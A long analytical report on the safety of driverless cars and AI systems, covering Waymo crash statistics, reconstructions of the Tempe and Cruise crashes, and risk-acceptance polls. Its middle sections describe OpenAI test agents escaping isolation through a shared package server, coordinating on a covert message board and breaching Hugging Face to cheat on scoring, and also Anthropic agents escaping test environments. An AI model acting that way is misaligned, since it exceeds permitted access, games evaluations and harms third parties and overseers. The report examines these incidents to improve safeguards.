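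The British government published ten draft safety principles in June 2026 and has since closed the consultation on them. Under these principles, cars should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards and avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Comparisons with human drivers must use data from comparable places and circumstances. In October the industry body techUK welcomed the decision to base the principles on behaviour instead of numerical targets, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026). Parliament still has to approve the final version. The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*, object that under the draft cars need only "seek to" minimise risk, and want it to require active steps. Without a numerical target, officials will have to decide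 how many lapses a careful and competent machine may have.

Industry standards define safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", which is close to the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, calls for a safety case from the developer of a vehicle without a human driver but sets no maximum crash rate. Waymo says it uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and crash data to check that judgement afterwards.

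### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. American regulators require the company to report crashes, including many minor ones. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with a human benchmark that it builds from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas:

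| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row depends on very few crashes. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 55 more such crashes over the same distance, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, of which Waymo had about 183 against an expected 1,024, the interval is 79% to 85%. Both intervals account for chance but assume that the benchmark is correct.

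The improvement varies greatly by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 collisions with other vehicles that injured someone, compared with the 404 expected of human drivers. They had 88 rear-end collisions that injured someone, compared with an expected 169. A car that never speeds or looks at a phone can avoid hitting others, but it has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind.

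Kusano and colleagues' 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, is the newest peer-reviewed version of this comparison that Waymo cites. Waymo researchers led the study, and the company uses the same methods for its later updates. Waymo also publishes the mileage and crash identifiers, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. It released the study as a preprint in July 2026, before peer review. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of 977 incidents involving driverless cars from all companies. They asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors. After excluding incidents that were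 not crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving, they judged 22% of the rest to be definitely or possibly reportable.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (ratio 0.32, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

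That second figure is almost the same as Waymo's 82%, although Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 3.77 per million miles and the institute's is 1.49. Waymo adds crashes that were not reported to the police and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues do neither, but they exclude Waymo's most trivial incidents, which lowers Waymo's rate too. Agreement between such different methods makes it less likely that one questionable choice produced the result. Both analyses depend on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied, so an error in those would affect both.

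Other companies publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable or possibly reportable crashes for Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, and 10 for Zoox, some with a safety driver on board. Cruise could have been safer or more dangerous than Waymo per mile, depending on how far its cars drove.

Researchers can compare the mix of crashes without knowing the mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify reports from every company and compared them with a national sample of human crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, human drivers hit another vehicle as often as they were hit. Driverless cars hit another vehicle only 0.12 times for every time they were hit. Without Waymo the figure was 0.14, but its uncertainty interval ran from 0 to 0.45 because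 the other companies had so few crashes. This suggests that when driverless cars from several companies are in rear-end crashes, they are rarely the ones that run into the vehicle in front. It doesn't show that those companies' cars crash less often than people do, because a fleet could have an unusual mix of crashes and still crash too often.

### Why deaths take longer to measure

Suppose that a driverless car really has half the human rate of some kind of crash. By the time human drivers would have had 12 such crashes, the car will typically have had 6. That is just enough evidence, because with 6 crashes the upper 95% limit on the true average is 11.8, slightly below 12. The distance required is therefore 12 divided by the human rate:

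| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Miles needed to show an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 3 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 57 million |
| Death | 0.022 | 550 million |

The first two rates come from Waymo's benchmark and the last from Teoh and colleagues, who counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving. Their rate is higher than the one fatal crash per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because they count a two-car crash twice.

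Waymo's lower injury rate became clear long before anyone could draw conclusions about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million miles, but this proves little because human drivers, at their usual rate, would have had only about one fatal crash over that distance. Over 271 million miles, they would have had about six. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison.

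The company has also simulated how its cars would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but they can't reveal a kind of fatal crash that only a driverless car would cause.

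### Choices behind the comparison

The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA (2026) considers it far too low a bar. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating the average doesn't by itself make a car "safe". A comparison with careful drivers would fit the British standard better, but nobody records how many miles careful people drive. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021 as a somewhat stricter benchmark. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers overall. In the invented example above, careful drivers crash a third less often than average, so a reduction of 82% would easily pass that test and a reduction of 20% would fail it.

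Under-reporting can change a result much more. Waymo uses a national estimate that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that correction, its human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and its advantage from 82% to 74%. For minor crashes, differences between cities matter too. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Injuries made up 53% of the human crashes in San Francisco's police records and 29% in Phoenix's, which suggests that San Francisco's records leave out more minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco is about 76% lower.

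Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because nobody is inside to be hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty. Among crashes of driverless cars from all companies that met a minimum severity, Jang found that 28% injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. For driverless cars with someone on board, the share was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Empty cars therefore can't explain its 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag.

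Waymo excludes freeways from both its own data and the benchmark because its cars have driven few miles on them, and none of its five areas has much snow. The benchmark accounts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day. The published reduction therefore applies to city streets in places with mild winters, and provides little evidence about safety on freeways or in snow.

Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, because separating them by version would leave too few crashes in each group. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the fleet's record so far, but a new version could handle an uncommon situation worse without noticeably changing the average.

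On 24 September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. The figure is an estimate of crashes avoided and assumes that each would have injured at least one person. It also assumes that every Waymo mile replaced a mile of average human driving, but some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or not travelled at all. Even so, Waymo's injury rate is low enough that its cars could drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose.

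### Releasing cars early or waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled American road deaths under different release policies. One policy allowed driverless cars on the roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, while the others required them to be 75% or 90% safer. Across hundreds of combinations of assumptions, early release saved more lives in nearly every case in the short term and in every case in the long term. In some cases it saved hundreds of thousands more. Waymo cites this work to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

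A much simpler model with invented numbers shows why. For each year,

lives saved = deaths if people did all the driving × driverless share of miles × safety advantage

Suppose that 40,000 people a year would die if people did all the driving, and that driverless cars' share of traffic grows by 2 percentage points a year after release. The first cars are 10% safer than people and improve by 8 percentage points a year, so they are 90% safer by the eleventh year. Early release saves about 25,500 lives in the first ten years. A government that waits until the cars are 90% safer saves none of those lives, and then starts with hardly any driverless cars on the road, when they could already have made up a fifth of traffic.

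The result depends heavily on the cars improving and on the public continuing to accept them. If a scandal after three years led to a ban until the end of year 15, early release would have saved only about 1,000 lives by then, compared with 10,800 if the government had waited until year 11 and avoided the scandal. Such a setback is plausible, since single crashes helped end the driverless programmes of both Uber and Cruise.

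The argument for early release also assumes that someone knows the cars are 10% safer. Showing a 10% reduction in fatal crashes would take more than 12 billion miles, by the method used in the table above. A regulator would have to rely on injuries, simulations and the safety case, and could easily approve a car that was 10% worse. Waymo's measured advantage in injury crashes is much larger than 10%, so the RAND model is a better argument for keeping Waymo's present service than for letting in a new company with no record.

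### Harms that an average can hide

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write UL 4600, argues that a lower average is not enough, because a fleet could reduce total deaths while shifting risk onto a particular group. Suppose human drivers would have killed 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, while driverless cars kill 30 of each. Total deaths fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths rise by half. Koopman also argues that a good overall record shouldn't excuse dangerous driving, since a court wouldn't accept that excuse from a human driver who ran a red light.

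Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists. Teoh and colleagues, using a smaller sample, found a cyclist crash rate 1.19 times the human rate. That estimate came from only three crashes, and its interval of 0.38 to 3.69 was too wide to show whether the rate was higher or lower than the human one. These data don't include separate figures for smaller groups, such as road workers or children getting off a school bus.

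American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. The Austin school district documented 19 occasions in autumn 2025 when Waymo's cars failed to wait, including one when a student was still crossing the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). Waymo's chief safety officer pointed to the company's low rate of pedestrian injuries but accepted that its cars should behave better, and the company recalled the software.

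According to the recall document quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the problem came from a sensible rule that Waymo's cars should not block buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The recall covered versions released from 20 August 2025, which shows that a fault can enter a fleet with a long, good record. No one reported a collision, so none of these violations appeared in the injury statistics.

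The repair may not have worked, because most of the recorded violations came after Waymo said it had finished. That timing led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, to open an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. To judge that claim, the regulator would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars have met since then and how often anyone was watching.

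The published comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have had repeated problems. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026 after at least 13 incidents in which its cars drove into closed freeway work zones. In November California barred its cars from freeways because of such incidents, and Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It issued another recall for closed lanes, was still working on the remedy, and said that nobody had been hurt, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). Koopman's objection applies here to road workers, because an average from city streets can't measure the danger they face on freeways.

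The verdict on a crash can depend on the standard used to judge it. In January 2026, a Waymo car near a primary school in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. That is a good argument if the comparison starts when the child appears, but a careful and competent driver might already have been going more slowly outside a school. Two federal agencies are investigating the crash.

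Cars in a driverless fleet share software, so one fault can appear in every city at once (a common-cause failure), whereas a bad human driver endangers only the people near one car. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Texas, and regulators estimated that all 3,791 vehicles in the resulting recall had the defect, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Shared software also let Waymo restrict the whole fleet on the day of the incident, which no regulator could do with thousands of human drivers.

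## What incident reports show about layers that failed

Crash statistics show how often driverless cars fail, but investigators have to study a single event closely to learn why several safeguards failed within the same few seconds. They have done this for two crashes involving self-driving cars and for a break-in by AI agents in July 2026. In each case, we can ask which layers existed, which failed and why, what ended the harm, and what the company changed.

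### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

In principle, the car had four layers. Uber's software could brake, and so could Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking system. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if needed. A camera filmed her so that managers could check that she was watching the road.

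The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour. It classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movements, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber's engineers had not allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, even though Uber's trainers taught operators to look out for such people and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

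Uber's self-driving car recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, held off braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision. Otherwise it would slow gently and sound an alert. In this case, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had accepted more misses to reduce false alarms, and it relied on the operator to catch the misses.

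The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it switched to one so that it could run more cars. If a second operator had looked away just as often, at unrelated times, both would have been looking away about 12% of the time. Skitka's flying experiments with two-person crews suggest that the real benefit might have been smaller, although a colleague's presence would probably have discouraged the operator from watching television.

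Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road. The emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, compared with 39 in the real crash. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the simulation probably overstates how well the braking would have worked, but even a much less reliable system would have given her a better chance.

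Managers seldom watched the recordings of operators, and usually did so only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year, which should have suggested that there were more violations. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

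The four layers therefore depended on one person's attention, which nobody was measuring. The NTSB attributed Uber's part in the crash to an inadequate safety culture. The company had no safety division and no formal safety plan. A good record on the route would have been weak evidence of safety. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so their chance of having one over that distance is only about 0.6%.

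Uber stopped its road tests the next day and resumed them nine months later, in December 2018, on a one-mile loop with a top speed of 25 miles an hour. By then it had removed the one-second delay, restored the second operator and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It had also resolved the technical conflict that had kept Volvo's braking switched off, by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system's braking command would take priority.

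### San Francisco, 2023

In San Francisco, a driverless car injured a pedestrian by pulling over, its fallback after a crash. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck the pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the car's software misread the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over while she was pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet and severely injuring her. According to the US Department of Justice, the car's detection system had not registered that anyone was under it.

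Pulling over is normally a sensible fallback because other traffic may hit a car stopped in a lane, but this time staying still would have been safer. The fallback relied on the same perception system that had just misread the crash, so a single error triggered the manoeuvre and kept the car from detecting the reason not to move. Cruise could have made the fallback more independent, for instance by requiring a remote employee to check the cameras before a car moved again after any collision.

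Regulators are also a layer of assurance, since they can take a fleet off the road, but they need to know what happened. Cruise has acknowledged that more than 100 of its employees, including some who briefed officials, knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. The company planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", expecting officials to ask questions. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, transmission problems hampered or prevented regulators from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud.

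California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, three weeks after the crash. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, criticised a "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024). The firm did not find that the evidence established intent to mislead, but in a later agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to the national road safety regulator. Comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers rely on such reports, so leaving out the worst part of a crash also makes those comparisons less reliable.

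### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the layers meant to contain the models. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet. It could obtain software only through an internal package server, which fetched approved material from outside. Security tools monitored the research network for suspicious activity. OpenAI ran the tests without the classifiers that its products use to block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

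The package server was the common cause of two failures. Agents used flaws in it to reach the internet, and they also used it to leave messages for other agents, though OpenAI meant to keep them separate. Between 11 and 13 July, they used leaked passwords and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, where they gained administrator-level access to part of its live systems and copied four private code repositories.

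OpenAI allowed three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. Many had tasks that were impossible as set. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

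A model's training to stay within its task is also a layer, and it failed on a large scale. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 active on the board when it began soon took part. Most ran on the same model and all could read the same messages, so their chances of refusing or raising an alarm were not independent. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded the main model for probing systems it was not supposed to touch.

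Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signals that the company missed or did not act on. The first came around 26 May, when an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet during training. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package server broke down, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

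Detection worked at least three times before the breach. Staff repaired the server but did not address the agents' behaviour, partly because incident managers did not yet understand what the messages meant. The alarm of 27 June came two weeks before the first agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems, which was ample time to halt a test.

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access, and announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. It did not find evidence that its agents were probably the attackers until 20 July, after an alarm about other activity by the agents.

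Besides adding the virtual machines and network barriers described earlier, OpenAI has removed the package server from this research environment and is specifying who may pause a test. It also tested some of the layers missing in July. When the models ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product, their tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. A reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, which already knew which behaviour to look for, but they suggest that the missing layers would have helped.

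### Anthropic's tests and OpenAI's September incident

Other developers have had similar failures. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had reported agents that escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Anthropic then disclosed at the end of July 2026 that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured tests. A configuration error like this is a source of common-cause failure from the start, because it gives every agent in the faulty environment the same way out.

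In OpenAI's incident of 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot. Monitors raised an alert far sooner than in July, but the run continued for more than two hours after a person had begun checking. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, that was much longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI's August rules allow. OpenAI then paused other training of its most capable models, which was far more drastic than promptly stopping one run.

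| Case | Layers that failed or were off | Shared cause | What ended the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Software braking, operator and supervision failed; Volvo's braking was off | Reliance on one operator's attention | Nothing before the impact |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Perception, fallback and disclosure | Perception error behind the fallback | The car stopped after 20 feet; the state later suspended the permit |
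| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Isolation, model training and response to alarms failed; product safeguards were off | Shared package server | Hugging Face cut off access |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Isolation and prompt response | None established | Staff stopped the run after two and a half hours |

### Did the layers work?

A defender of layered assurance could argue that the layers worked in the AI incidents because the damage was limited. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data, and some controls stopped individual attempts. For example, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's first attempt to reach the internet, and Hugging Face's permissions prevented another from exploring further. These barriers delayed the agents, although other agents found ways around them.

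But other factors did much to limit the damage. The agents were looking for clues about a test score, and agents with the same access that were trying to destroy data could have done far more harm. Many of their runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended early on 12 July for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. The layer that finally worked belonged to the victim, Hugging Face. OpenAI could not have counted that layer in a safety case for its test because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. In Tempe, no layer limited the harm.

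A critic could cite the package server and Cruise's fallback to argue that the layers were never independent, so counting them was misleading from the start. But Volvo's braking was independent of Uber's system. Uber hadn't built it, it used its own radar and camera, and it would probably have saved the woman's life if Uber had left it on. OpenAI's product safeguards were also off by choice. Hugging Face's detection was independent of OpenAI's, and it worked.

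Switching layers off can matter as much as failures with a common cause. Suppose that four independent layers each miss one dangerous event in ten, so that one event in 10,000 gets past all of them. If engineers switch off two for a test, one in 100 gets through. To compensate, one of the remaining layers would have to become 100 times as reliable, and OpenAI had no evidence that its isolation was that strong. OpenAI had a good reason to turn the classifiers off, because it couldn't measure how well a model hacks if the model refused to do it. But removing those refusals also meant that the test needed stronger isolation than ordinary use. Similarly, a hospital that wanted to measure its AI's errors without the checking program would have to keep the unchecked drafts away from patients.

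The incidents also cast doubt on the assumption that a layer has done its job once it raises an alarm. OpenAI's monitors raised alarms in June, early July and September, and each time the outcome depended on how people responded. If staff stop only half of the correctly flagged harmful actions in time, improving a monitor's detection rate from 90% to 99% lowers the share that get through from 55% to only about 50%.

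### What a few investigations leave out

Investigators seldom study a layer that works, so a reader who sees only incident reports will underestimate how often the layers succeed. For example, Uber's operators routinely met pedestrians away from crosswalks, and on most evenings either the car or the operator presumably avoided them, but those encounters produced no accident reports.

Companies also influence what outsiders learn. The NTSB has a legal mandate to investigate, and it could compare Uber's data with recordings from Volvo's own modules. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the law firm that reviewed Cruise's disclosures has both Cruise and GM as clients. He adds that the firm documented Cruise's internal discussions at length but wrote nothing about GM's.

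Wijk and colleagues had much better access than outsiders usually get: six days at OpenAI, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded how well its safeguards worked, its own investigation and its planned repairs, which matter most for layered assurance. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they write that it made no important redactions beyond those they note. They admit considering whether harsh wording might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

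The main evidence for how OpenAI's layers failed is therefore OpenAI's own account. It is more credible because it includes embarrassing details, such as the decision not to stop the test in June. Early accounts can still be wrong, and Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes corrections that the organisations involved made to their published versions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

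Even complete and honest reports on these cases would not provide a failure rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many comparable tests they have run. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them, or a few per cent, joined the message board. That share is not a failure rate either, because the agents recruited one another, so the result is closer to one large failure than to 1,200 separate ones.

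A single incident is better suited to testing an assumption in a safety case. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that an agent without direct internet access could not reach other companies' systems. To make that argument now, the developer would need evidence about every shared service the agent can use and about who will stop the test when an alarm sounds.

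## What surveys and expert estimates show about the risk people accept

Crash records and investigations can show how large a risk is, but not how much risk people are willing to accept. Researchers have studied this question since the 1960s, first by observing what people do and later by asking them.

### Behaviour and stated preferences

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. He assumed that trial and error had led society to a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of familiar activities. He compared each activity's death rate per hour with its estimated benefit in dollars. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation.

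But people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't afford a safer option. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how safe each ought to be. The participants thought most current risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption. They also worried more about risks that were new, hard to control or dreadful to imagine. In related work by the same group, League members estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, yet ranked it the riskiest.

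When psychologists repeated the 1978 study almost 40 years later with a more diverse group of Americans, they found nearly the same ranking, and dread had become more influential. Dread may be reasonable, because it partly reflects the possibility of many deaths at once, which an annual average can hide. But it makes a single risk limit for all technologies hard to defend. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed the early research and doubted that anyone could identify a "socially acceptable" threshold of risk.

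### How safe AI has to be

In a survey published in 2019, Peng Liu and colleagues asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various death rates from cars. Some judged driverless cars, and others judged cars with human drivers. The responses implied that driverless cars had to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers to be tolerable. Half the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than that of current traffic.

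Waymo's rate of injury crashes is between five and six times lower than its human benchmark. If deaths followed the same pattern, which nobody has yet shown, Waymo would meet the lower standard but fall far short of the higher one. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, who studied Americans' safety demands in 2021, suggest that people set such high standards partly because most drivers believe they are safer than average, so a car that only beats the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

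In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) surveyed hospital staff in Copenhagen whose department had just started using an AI program to diagnose knee osteoarthritis. The program had misclassified its first patient. At a morning conference, radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators answered on their phones how often human readers "may" make mistakes in this diagnosis, and how often AI models may. The 44 people in the analysis allowed humans an average error rate of 11.3% and AI 6.8%. Earlier research had found an error rate of 13% for the program and 10–14% for people, so the staff wanted the AI to make roughly half as many errors as people do.

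The result is fragile. The researchers excluded a 45th person, who would have allowed an error rate of 30% for humans and 80% for AI. Including that person would shrink the gap from 4.5 to about 3.3 percentage points, and the published figures imply that it would no longer be statistically significant. Everyone also answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their answer about AI. And the staff might have been much stricter about cancer, since a wrong diagnosis of knee osteoarthritis isn't fatal.

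### Polls on waiting for proof

Polls about more advanced AI usually ask whether developers should wait until someone has shown that it is safe. The best-known example is an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults sponsored by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that Max Tegmark co-founded and that organised the Superintelligence Statement. According to the polling firm Bryson Gillette's report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents first read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also rated reasons for and against developing it, including the possible extinction of humanity.

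When respondents then said how the development of superhuman AI should proceed, 64% gave one of the two most cautious answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% said never and 34% wanted confirmation first that people could control it and make it safe. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarised the second answer with the stronger word "proven". A respondent might accept a good safety case, which leaves some residual risk, as confirmation but not as proof.

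The alternative offered affects people's answers even more than the wording does. The AI Policy Institute, which also works to influence AI policy, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). One option was to ban systems more powerful than today's until research could "prove that these systems would be safe". The ban drew 63% when the only other choice was no regulation, but 21% when the alternative was mandatory guardrails, which 66% chose.

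*The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) concludes that supporters of the ban were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry. That is plausible, but the question described guardrails as "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control", which a voter could easily take as a promise that the guardrails would always work. The 66% therefore didn't necessarily agree to any residual risk.

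In the same poll, 82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. At least 48% must have both agreed with this and preferred guardrails to the ban. These answers are compatible because the ban covered any more powerful system and required proof of safety, not a demonstration of control. People also find it easy to agree with a cautious statement when the question mentions no drawbacks.

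Two polls not backed by an AI policy group used other conditions. In summer 2025, the survey firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults about pausing development of AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, as reported in *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,202 adults in late September 2026, according to the Korean journalist 최 in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*. The Quinnipiac figures below come from El Balad's Arabic news report, *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

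| Poll | What respondents chose or supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Verasight, 2025 | Pause until stronger regulations are in place | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban until research proves safety, instead of no regulation | 63% |
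| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same ban, instead of guardrails | 21% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Pause until someone can assess safety | 30% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slow down for the same purpose | 47% |

Most Americans seem to want AI development to be slower and more closely checked, but only a minority choose a halt when a question also offers slower development or development with stronger safeguards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same preference for slowing AI over stopping it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults the same month, 55% said a slowdown would be good and 13% said bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

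None of the questions in the table includes a probability, so a regulator can't learn from the answers whether people would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, a 1 in a billion chance, or none.

### Using AI despite misgivings

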